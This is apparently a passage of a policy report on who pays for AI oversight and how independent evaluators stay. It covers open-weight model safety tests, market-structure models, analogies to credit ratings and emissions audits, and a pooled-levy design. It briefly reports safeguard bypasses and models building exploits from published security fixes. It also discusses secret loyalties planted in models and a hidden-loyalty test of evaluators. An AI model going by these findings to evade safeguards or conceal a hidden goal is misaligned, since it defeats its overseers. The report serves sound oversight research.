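Since April 2026 one large company, Anthropic, has paid for much of the search for such flaws. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but withheld it from general sale (Chmura 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Instead, it gave the model to trusted defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could search important software before attackers had anything similar. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues 2026).

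At the launch, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Credits cost Anthropic less than their list price, but the search for flaws still received much more support than the repairs. In November, *Infosecurity Magazine* reported on a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. Anthropic's public list showed 217 flaws as fixed, with 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers. If maintainers had fixed those 217 at a steady rate since April, clearing the rest at the same rate would take about thirteen years. Maintainers may speed up, and some repairs may be missing from the list.

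A company can find flaws faster by buying more computing power, but someone who understands the program has to confirm each flaw, change the code without breaking anything and release a new version, which users must then install. If a search finds 1,000 flaws a month and maintainers can fix 100, the backlog grows by 900 a month. Doubling the search budget would add another 1,000 a month to the backlog, while paying maintainers would reduce it.

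Publishing a security fix can even help attackers for a while. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. Each fix showed which code had been wrong, and the model used that information to build attacks on six recent Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Just loading a web page could let an attacker read a user's files and steal saved passwords.

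Anthropic has a commercial reason to favour finding vulnerabilities over fixing them, because thousands of discoveries advertise its model, while the credit for a repair goes mostly to the maintainer. Z.ai publicized a similar count, reporting that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Evidently, a developer that gives its model away can still have an interest in paying for this kind of safety work.

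### Who has tested open-weight models

Governments have paid for many of the most detailed tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, examined DeepSeek's models in 2025. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on servers it controlled. It tested the model's cyber abilities, its safeguards and its resistance to hijacking by malicious instructions. Z.ai had published no results of its own in these three areas. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building a working attack and were not framed as openly malicious.

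CAISI works for a government that competes with China, which could bias it against Chinese models, but it also reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 probably resisted hijacking better than other open models. Anyone who doubts CAISI's results can download the same weights and repeat at least the tests it has made public, whereas readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic have no comparable way to check it.

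Testing is harder before the weights are out. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, four days before the deadline for releasing its weights. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only a selective set of tests. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to build attacks. Neither institute had the power to block the release.

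Companies and non-profits have tested open models too. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In October, the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, which completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute published a test on October 30 that found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

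Anthropic, a direct competitor, paid for one of the most critical assessments. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic gains if customers or lawmakers become wary of open models, and it chose which techniques to try. But others can check the result for GLM-5.3, and CAISI had published a separate assessment of the model's cyber abilities twelve days earlier.

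| Tester | Open model | Date | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco and University of Pennsylvania | DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Probably Cisco |
| CAISI | DeepSeek models | September 2025 | US taxpayers |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | US taxpayers |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | July 2026 | UK taxpayers |
| UK AISI / CAISI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | UK and US taxpayers |
| SaferAI | GLM-5.2 | Summer 2026 | Unknown |
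| Z.ai and partners | GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Z.ai, perhaps with its partners |
| Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | Anthropic |
| Irregular | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | Unknown |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | Epoch AI, which relies partly on donations |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | Japanese taxpayers |

Academics contributed less visibly. Both CAISI and AISI used ExploitBench, a test of models' ability to build attacks that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wrote and published. Tsinghua and Nankai universities also helped Z.ai test GLM-5.3, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026).

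It is therefore true that anyone can test an open model, but taxpayers paid for five of the eleven tests in the table. The testers also concentrated on the same few famous models, and mostly on hacking. A small company's altered copy of GLM-5.3 attracts much less interest, even if the company has removed the safeguards.

Developers could also have to pay for outside tests. According to a summary by Future of Life Institute (2025), the EU's code of practice for AI, which binds only the companies that sign it, requires them to have independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. A company can skip the outside assessment if it has shown that the model is as safe as an earlier one, or if it can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

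### A few companies release the leading open models

The fifty equal companies in the example were users, but far fewer companies develop the leading open models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists 18 key open-weight releases from February 2023 to August 2026. Eight companies made them, and all four of the 2026 releases came from Z.ai and Moonshot. The newsletter Interconnects AI counts more suppliers of open models than of closed ones but calls adoption of open models "brutally concentrated".

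These developers differ greatly in what they can afford. The hypothetical $60 million evaluator would have cost Z.ai more than half of its 2025 revenue of $105 million. But investors valued the company at about $65 billion in July 2026, according to CAISI, and could supply the money if they thought it worthwhile. Amazon, which released the open model Ergo on December 1, could easily fund the evaluator.

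A developer's reasons to pay for oversight depend more on what it sells than on how wealthy it is. Amazon rents out computers, so it can profit from a safe open model whoever made it. Z.ai sells access to models that other companies may host more cheaply, so it captures less of the benefit. But both have reputations to protect, and Z.ai's conduct changed within two months. It released GLM-5.2 in June without publishing a safety framework, but in August it delayed GLM-5.3 and published the model's cyber scores. Z.ai may have delayed the new model because GLM-5.2 was criticized or because the new model was more dangerous.

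### How long the leaders' safeguards last

A safeguard on a closed model loses much of its value once an open model can do the same things. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag by finding the first day a public closed model reached an open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

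| Measured by | Ability | Date | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | About 3 months |

The two earlier general figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the October figure for hacking comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The methods differ, so the table doesn't establish a trend, but AISI found a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025.

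Public benchmarks may make open models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't prepare for. Similarly, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did much worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on a private programming test, although Z.ai had placed it above the later Opus 4.7. Closed developers also use models internally before selling them, so the gap to the most capable models in existence is longer than any figure in the table.

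Precautions tailored to one model are harder to justify when open models are close behind closed ones. Suppose a safeguard costs a closed model's developer $10 million and saves it $2 million a month until criminals can get the same ability from an open model. The safeguard saves $24 million if open models are a year behind. If they are four months behind, it saves $8 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer won't pay for it. A safeguard that also works on the next model can still be worth buying, because it guards against misuse of each new ability while only closed models have it.

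OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before they can use the models most capable of hacking. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that open models have made such limits largely pointless. The limits certainly drive away some honest customers, who can download GLM-5.3 without registering. But in July they still kept important abilities from attackers. On 41 ExploitBench tasks, the best closed models gained full control of the target program in an average of 20, while the open model Kimi K3 did so in none.

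AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix software before attackers have the same abilities. Glasswing's defenders had less than six months. Fasano and colleagues wrote on September 29 that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". At that time, most of the flaws on Anthropic's list still had no recorded fix.

The gap between closed and open models would shrink if only the closed developers slowed down, as Amodei has proposed for companies in democratic countries. Open developers who are six months behind would catch up in a year if they kept their pace and the leaders halved theirs. The leaders' safeguards would then no longer keep any capability from criminals, who could download an equally capable open model. But open developers might slow down too, because some of them train on the output of closed models and would have less to copy.

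## Which market structure gives the most credible oversight

When a market has more companies, each has less reason to pay for oversight, but an evaluator depends less on any one of them. A simple model can combine the two effects. Its numbers are invented to illustrate the trade-off and aren't estimates for the real AI industry.

### Combining money and independence

Suppose n equal companies free-ride on one another. In the square-root example, a company with market share s wants total spending of 400s², so n companies with a share of 1/n each spend 400/n² between them. Suppose also that they split the bill equally, and that an evaluator reports bad news about a client with probability 1 − 1/n. An evaluator with one client then stays silent, because it would lose all its income, while one with ten clients reports nine times out of ten. Credible oversight is spending multiplied by the chance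 of reporting:

(400/n²) × (1 − 1/n).

Multiplying spending by the chance of reporting gives 0 for one company, 50 for two, about 30 for three and 3.6 for ten. Two companies do best because adding a third company cuts spending by more than half, from 100 to 44, but raises the chance of reporting only from 1/2 to 2/3.

The best number of companies rises to three if a developer can block bad news at each of four steps. An evaluator must obtain access, get permission to ask the right question, keep the evidence in its report and publish. If each step succeeds with probability 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of companies, all four succeed with probability (1 − 1/n)⁴, which is about 6% for two companies and 20% for three.

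For k steps, write x for 1/n. Credible oversight is then 400x²(1 − x)ᵏ, which is greatest when 2(1 − x) = kx, so

n = 1 + k/2.

The best number of companies is three with four steps and six with ten. With one step, the result is 1.5, and two companies do better than one.

Spending may also be the wrong quantity to multiply in the model, since the first money spent achieves the most. With n companies, spending of 400/n² saves the industry 800/n. If savings replace spending in the basic model, two companies still do best, but adding a third reduces the result by only 11%, compared with 41% when the model uses spending. With savings and four steps, five companies do best.

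| Number of companies | Basic model | Four steps | Savings instead of spending | Law fixes spending at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 6.3 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | 29.6 | 8.8 | 178 | 267 |
| 5 | 12.8 | 6.6 | 128 | 320 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 72 | 360 |

Even the figure of zero credible oversight under a monopoly is an assumption. A monopolist spends 400, so if its evaluator reported bad news one time in eight, credible oversight would be 50, the same as with two companies. An evaluator with a conscience or loyal donors, such as METR, might well report bad news more often than that.

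Assuming that companies split the bill equally may overstate the benefit of having more companies. Olson expected the largest member of a group to pay for everyone. If a company with 40% of the market does so, it spends 64 and the others add nothing, so the evaluator has only one paying client, however many companies there are.

If four companies act together towards evaluators, for example through a shared certification body, the chance that an evaluator reports bad news falls to zero, as it does with a monopolist. If the companies still free-ride on each other's funding, they spend only 25, and the public gets neither the funding a monopolist would provide nor the independence evaluators have when companies compete.

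Rivals can agree on a lower standard, as three German carmakers did when they limited the size of the tanks that hold a fluid for cleaning diesel exhaust. Smaller tanks left more room for luggage but caused more pollution, and the agreement spared each company from comparison with a cleaner German rival.

The case for concentration depends on free-riding, so it weakens if the law fixes how much companies spend. With total spending fixed at 400, each extra company makes the evaluator more independent without reducing total spending, as the last column of the table shows. Concentration would keep only practical advantages, such as having fewer companies to collect money from. But if each company may still choose its own evaluator, the result also depends on how many evaluators compete for the work.

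### Why more inspectors can mean more leniency

Suppose each evaluator independently has a 20% chance of missing a real danger. If three evaluators examine a model and all must publish, the danger stays hidden only if all three miss it, which happens 0.8% of the time. If the developer may consult all three privately and publish the most favourable report, the danger stays hidden whenever any of them misses it, which happens 49% of the time. With ten evaluators, the chance is about one in ten million if all must publish and 89% if the developer chooses the report. Evaluators who share methods tend to miss the same things, which would bring all these figures closer to 20%.

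In this example every evaluator is honest, but competition can also change how evaluators behave. The best evidence of this comes from bond ratings and vehicle inspections.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated corporate bond ratings until a third agency, Fitch, grew into a serious competitor. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses these differences to study how the two older agencies responded between 1995 and 2006.

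They found that ratings became more generous where Fitch gained market share. A rise of 14 percentage points in its share was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one firm in five. The estimate fell to one in nine when they followed the same firms over time and allowed for changes in the firms' finances. Ratings also became less informative about bond yields and defaults. Firms with poor ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with good ones where Fitch's share was low, compared with 2.2 times where it was high.

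Becker and Milbourn think competition made a good reputation less valuable. Suppose an agency can earn 40 today by inflating a rating, but will lose its share of 100 in future fees when investors find out. If two agencies split the market equally, it would lose 50 and so refuses to inflate the rating, but if three do, it would lose only 33 and so agrees. Becker and Milbourn doubt that issuers shopping for the best rating explain their results, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated nearly all US corporate bonds whether or not the issuer paid.

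Fitch did not pick industries at random, so other differences between industries may explain Becker and Milbourn's result. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used the same measure of competition but accounted for unobserved differences between industries, and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. Becker and Milbourn had tried to rule out such differences, finding for example that Fitch's growth was unrelated to an industry's profits or demand for debt. The evidence from corporate bonds remains disputed.

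Studies of other ratings have conflicting findings too. *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* found that new agencies rated complex securities higher than established agencies did, and it found suggestive evidence that the established agencies then became more generous. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated government debt higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, another competitor, did.

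A newcomer can compete by being strict. When Standard & Poor's (S&P) began rating insurers, it demanded higher standards than the established agency, A.M. Best, for a similar rating. *Information effect of entry into credit ratings* found that the better insurers in each A.M. Best category sought a rating from S&P as well, presumably to show that they were stronger than the others. A careful AI developer might hire a strict evaluator for the same reason, but only if customers could tell strict evaluators from lenient ones.

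Drivers have less reason to want a strict inspector, because the pollution from their cars mostly harms other people. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations could not compete by charging less. Most stations could earn much more from repairs than from tests, and a driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return the next year.

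Each additional station within a fifth of a mile raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points, or about 0.09 after Bennett and colleagues allowed for its make, age, mileage and location. That is small, but only 7% of cars failed, so one more competitor meant that about one failing car in a hundred passed instead. The details point to cheating for customers' sake:

- **Fleet stations.** Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours.
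- **Older cars.** The effect appeared mainly in cars from before the 2001 model year. The rules made it easier for a mechanic to pass these by erasing their fault codes.
- **New stations.** A new station with no neighbours was stricter than established ones, but its pass rate rose about four times as fast with each competitor. With five or more nearby, it was the more lenient.

The first competitor may matter far more than later ones. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) studied more than 50 local car inspection markets in Chile, about half of which had a single company. The government decides how many companies may operate in each market. Between 2013 and 2024 it added competitors in 13 of them, mostly because the number of cars had grown. The researchers used over 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to compare results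 before and after the new companies entered.

A new competitor raised a car's chance of passing at the existing company by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions tests rose from 90% to 95%, halving the failure rate. The increase was largest where a monopoly had ended, and it began about six months before the competitor opened, perhaps because stations were already building a reputation for easy passes. Air pollution then rose by about 20% in the affected markets.

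When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, where many stations already compete, they found almost no effect. New York's small effect may therefore mean that most stations were already lenient. New York officials did nearly 7,000 audits in 2010 but revoked only 66 licences and suspended 109. Stations are harder to punish when they all cheat, because no station's pass rate stands out.

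Competition between inspectors seems most dangerous when the inspected party chooses its inspector, outsiders suffer the harm, and mistakes take years to appear. AI evaluation currently meets all three conditions. Becker and Milbourn mention research that found benefits from competition among stock analysts, but investors pay for that work, at least indirectly, and soon learn whether the forecasts were right.

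Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each local market to a single inspection company, chosen by competitive tender, but also suggest keeping several companies and assigning drivers to them. A single inspector suits cars better than AI. One angry driver can't threaten a station with thousands of customers. A sole AI evaluator with three equal clients, however, would depend on each for a third of its income unless the law compelled them to use it. It would also miss 20% of dangers in the example, while three evaluators that all had to publish would together miss 0.8%. Several evaluators are better than one, provided that developers can't choose between them.

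### Four possible structures

Of the four market structures below, a market with a few rivals seems to give the most credible oversight if companies and donors must supply it voluntarily. This conclusion is tentative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widely spread AI is automatically safe, because the consequences depend on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions.

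| Structure | Who pays | Who or what is left unwatched | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single national project | Taxpayers | The project and the officials who control it | Inspectors whom the government can't dismiss |
| A few rivals | Large companies and donors | Internal models and practices that all rivals share | Joint control over evaluators, or one company far ahead |
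| A few leaders closely followed by open models | Leaders for their own models, mainly taxpayers for open ones | Private and altered copies | A longer lead, or compulsory tests before release |
| A diffuse market | Taxpayers or nobody | Small developers and harm that arises between systems | Very cheap tests or compulsory payment |

### A single national project

Some people want the United States and its allies to merge their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether this would make the world safer.

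The clearest benefit of a single project is less racing. It would have no Western competitor to beat, so it could spend longer on safety tests. But teams inside it might still compete, and a government could instead regulate several companies to stop them from cutting corners. Merging would also end the useful kinds of competition, such as companies publishing safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

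Merging American AI projects could ease or intensify competition with China. Pooling computing power might give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the American project's work. The American project might also be hard to pause if politicians had justified it as a way to beat China.

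A single project would probably be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, and it might employ so many people in so many buildings that thieves would have as many ways in as before.

Merging three AI companies into one project would weaken oversight most by removing skilled outsiders. While the companies are separate, engineers at two of them understand the technology and gain if they expose misconduct at the third. After a merger they would all have the same employer. Forethought thinks a single project could therefore plant a secret loyalty in its models with less risk of discovery. The project's designers could add safeguards, such as a ban on lobbying or a duty to let other companies adapt and sell its models. But its leaders might later persuade the government to drop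 these rules, whereas a company can't simply abolish its competitors.

Forethought is very unsure, but concludes that a single AI project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It would reconsider if governments could protect only one project from theft, if regulation failed to restrain rival companies, or if someone designed convincing checks on a single project. It also puts the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many other researchers' estimates. Someone who thinks such a disaster is more likely has more reason to accept concentrated power in exchange for less racing.

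Some supporters say a merger is inevitable because training costs keep rising. Forethought replies that higher costs favour fewer projects, but not necessarily just one. If AGI would earn $300 billion in total and cost each project $100 billion to train, two projects could split the revenue equally and both make a profit.

The strongest argument that Forethought's comparison leaves out is that a government could pay for oversight with public money. A government can count the savings to everyone, and in the square-root example the best spending for society is 48,400. If a national project spent that much and its inspectors reported 1% of bad news, credible oversight would be 484, almost ten times the result for two companies. But a government in a hurry might spend far less, and inspectors who answered to the project's leaders might report nothing.

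The United States is not close to a single project. President Trump said in June that he was open to partial public ownership of AI companies, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026). In the autumn he chose four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", but Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that it has no statutory authority. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Ackerman wants the government to go much further because he thinks oligarchs can't be trusted with such a dangerous technology. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control and ownership, and points out that every major technological revolution brings similar demands.

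Partial government ownership would leave several rivals in the market but could make the government a more lenient overseer. If it owned 20% of a developer worth $1 trillion, a critical report that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the government $20 billion.

A project run by several governments, which Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores, might avoid some of these problems. If inspectors answered to five governments and any one of them could protect the inspectors, no single government could silence them. But all five would want the project to succeed, so they might overlook the same faults.

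### A few rivals

Competitors can check one another at their own expense. An engineer at one company can use another's product, find a fault and publicize it, as Anthropic did with Z.ai's open model. The tested company can't stop this by cancelling a contract. But competitors see only what a company releases, and they have little reason to expose something they also do. If three developers all use unreleased models with few outside checks, none of them gains by drawing attention to the practice.

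Rivalry can also tempt companies to cheat on tests. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that used on-road emissions data, because Volkswagen had fitted devices that recognized laboratory tests. The researchers measured competition by each carmaker's market share and the number of similar models available to buyers, and found more cheating where competition was fiercer. A few AI developers in a close race might feel the same pressure, so having few companies helps oversight less when none has a comfortable lead.

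Developers also control most of the expertise and access that outsiders need. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez warn that regulators can't write good rules if nearly everyone who understands frontier models works for the companies being regulated. They argue that society doesn't have to choose between a few powerful labs and open models without safety checks. They propose new non-profit institutions that would train researchers, advise policymakers and do their own frontier research, with lasting support from governments, companies and philanthropists.

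Such an institution would need far more money than an evaluator does. Matching 1% of Anthropic's spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026 would cost about $400 million a year. Asawa and Gonzalez acknowledge that today's leading laboratories began with similar ideals and took on profit-seeking investors because research was so expensive. If companies supplied most of an institution's money, it could face the same conflict of interest as existing evaluators.

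### A few leaders closely followed by open models

The AI industry at the end of 2026 is closest to this structure. Suppose competition from open models soon makes the leaders' safeguards much less valuable, which halves what the leaders save by paying for oversight. In the square-root example, two leaders would then spend a quarter as much, 25 instead of 100, and credible oversight would fall from 50 to 12.5.

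Outsiders can freely test the open models, which makes up for part of that loss. Researchers can also use open models to develop methods that later help them examine closed ones. But all of this reveals little about what the leaders do with unreleased models.

Leading developers' safeguards would be more valuable if their lead were longer. With a very short lead, they could be paying mainly to prevent accidents in their own products. Compulsory tests before open weights are released would catch some dangers in time, but only if they covered developers abroad. Without such rules, public institutes will probably have to keep paying for much of the testing.

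### A diffuse market

In the model, a hundred equal companies that free-ride would together spend 0.04 on oversight. Their evaluator would be almost perfectly independent but would have almost no money. Liability would help little if most companies were too small to pay for serious harm. Either taxpayers would have to fund the oversight, or the law would have to make companies pay for it.

Testing each company's product separately might also miss the main danger. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that AGI may first appear as a network of specialized AI agents instead of a single model. Each agent might be harmless alone, but the network could do things that none of the agents' owners intended. Testing every pair among 1,000 agents would take 499,500 tests, and the dangerous combination might involve more than two agents.

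Someone would therefore have to oversee the whole network. *Distributional AGI Safety* acknowledges a tension between a decentralized market and the central points of oversight it would still need. A market with thousands of developers could end up with a single overseer, and any company or government that captured that overseer would weaken the checks on every developer.

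## Taking the money without giving the payer control

A government can make AI companies pay for oversight without letting them choose who does it. One way is a pooled levy, a compulsory fee that companies pay into a fund they don't control. The fund chooses and pays the evaluators. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues propose a detailed version in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). Some of them work for organizations that promote or carry out AI evaluation, which could gain from such a fund.

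### How a levy would work

In the design by Kalkar and colleagues, a law requires developers to pay into a fund in advance, so a developer can't hold back money because it dislikes a report. The fee rises with the amount of work the developer creates, for example by changing its models often. A public body approves the fund's budget, and independent accountants audit the fund every year.

One body decides which evaluators are qualified. A separate fund administrator, in which neither developers nor evaluators have a say, chooses a qualified evaluator for each job. Evaluators bid by submitting a plan for what they will test, how they will test it, and what evidence they need. A committee rejects bidders that lack the necessary skills or security, then compares the prices of the rest. The developer may object that an evaluator has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification,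 but it can't ask for a different evaluator in the hope of a more favorable report.

If the developer refuses to hand over records, an arbitrator decides whether it must. An evaluator that still lacks evidence can say so in its report, which prevents the developer from obtaining a pass by withholding information. The fund pays the evaluator for completing agreed stages of the work. It doesn't pay extra for a favourable result, or for a long list of faults, because that could tempt evaluators to exaggerate them.

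The body that approves evaluators also rechecks a random sample of their finished assessments, along with any that have high stakes or drew a credible complaint. An evaluator whose conclusions lack support has to redo the analysis at its own expense, and one that fails repeatedly can lose its approval.

The developer can dispute a finding before a panel of other evaluators but can't suppress it, and unresolved faults stay on the record. The full report goes to the developer and the approving body. The public gets a shorter statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limits. Readers might learn no more from this statement than from METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic, but the approving body, which Anthropic doesn't control, would have seen the full report.

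These rules would help the $60 million evaluator that stayed silent because it had only three clients. Under a levy, no developer can drop the evaluator, so it loses no income by publishing a critical report. It would publish even if the industry had only one developer.

A developer could still tempt the evaluator in other ways, such as by quietly offering it a consulting contract worth $8 million in return for a mild report. If the evaluator has a 10% chance of being exposed and would then lose its whole $60 million income, its expected loss is $6 million, so it accepts. If the fund also rechecks one assessment in five and always recognizes a cover-up, the chance of exposure rises to 28% and the expected loss to $16.8 million, so the evaluator refuses.

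### Fees that companies already pay

After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Listed companies and brokers must pay its fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. The PCAOB inspects a selection of audits, much as an AI fund would recheck assessments. But its fees pay for the inspectors, while each listed company still chooses and pays its own auditor.

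Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines. A company can't take its application to a more lenient agency, but it does run the clinical trials that the FDA reviews. Under a similar arrangement, AI developers would pay for a public agency to review tests they had run themselves, which would leave them in control of much of the evidence.

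The Health Effects Institute studies how air pollution harms health. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry fund it jointly. Its research and review committees judge projects independently of these sponsors and of each other. The sponsors' interests differ, which makes it harder for either to steer the results. But the institute studies pollution in general, so a carmaker has less to lose from one of its findings than an AI developer has from a report on its own model.

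Meta alone funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Meta's platforms. It put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years, or about $22 million a year. Because the trust is irrevocable, Meta can't take the money back, and it can't dismiss a board member without the consent of separate trustees. But Meta decides whether to top up the trust, so the board is independent only until the money runs low.

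None of these precedents combines compulsory payment with the assignment of auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and two colleagues wrote that the audited party hired its auditor directly in every market they knew of, and they tested what would happen if it didn't.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, though the rules included safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban firms that filed false reports. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost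 around 40,000. Some auditors were probably saving money by skipping some measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change these incentives. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 plants in a treatment group and left the other 240 under the old rules. The treatment ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010 and had four parts:

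- **Assignment.** The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- **Central payment.** A common pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year, enough to cover the work.
- **Rechecks.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the pool paid the more accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

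Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked plants under the old rules. Those plants' auditors had reported that 93% met the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but the colleges found that only 41% did. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, the colleges found 56% of readings within the limits, while auditors had reported about 84%.

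The treatment cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not end them. In the treatment group, 39% of the auditors' figures for particles still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the rechecks. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported higher pollution at the treatment plants than at the control plants, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors.

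Plants in the treatment group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of plants under the old rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the difference was in water pollution. Part of it came from extreme readings at a few plants under the old rules, and capping the most extreme values reduces the estimate to 0.14 or 0.11.

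The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, and they risked the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or disconnected the electricity in more than 70% of its responses to readings over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of its responses to readings just above it. Honest auditing seems to have reduced pollution mainly where plants expected the regulator to act on the results.

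Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They could not separate the effects of its parts, because every plant in the treatment group got the whole package. Reported pollution jumped at those plants when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay helped, but the researchers had not randomized that change.

They also argue that each part depends on the others. Without rechecks, auditors could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings. Without assignment, auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency. A fund that paid AI evaluators centrally but let developers choose them could not be relied on to cut false reports by anything like 80%.

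### What may not carry over to AI

The experiment tested how the pool spent its money but not how a government would raise it. The researchers had collected the funds themselves, so no plant had a reason to resist a fee or lobby to abolish it. The treatment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that over a longer period the engineers who repeat the readings might start to collude with the auditors.

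Pollution is easier to check than AI. The law set a limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre, and a second engineer could measure the same chimney ten days later. No such limit exists for deception in an AI model, and two honest evaluators may interpret the same transcript differently. A recheck could show that an evaluator skipped a test but might not show whether their judgment was right.

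A method from forensic science could partly solve this problem. Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing evaluators' skill with simulated cases mixed into their ordinary work. A fund could take an open-weight model, train a hidden loyalty into it and assign it to an evaluator as if it were a normal job. The fund would know what the evaluator ought to find. This could work for tests of finished models, but not for evaluators embedded in a developer, who would know whose records they were reading.

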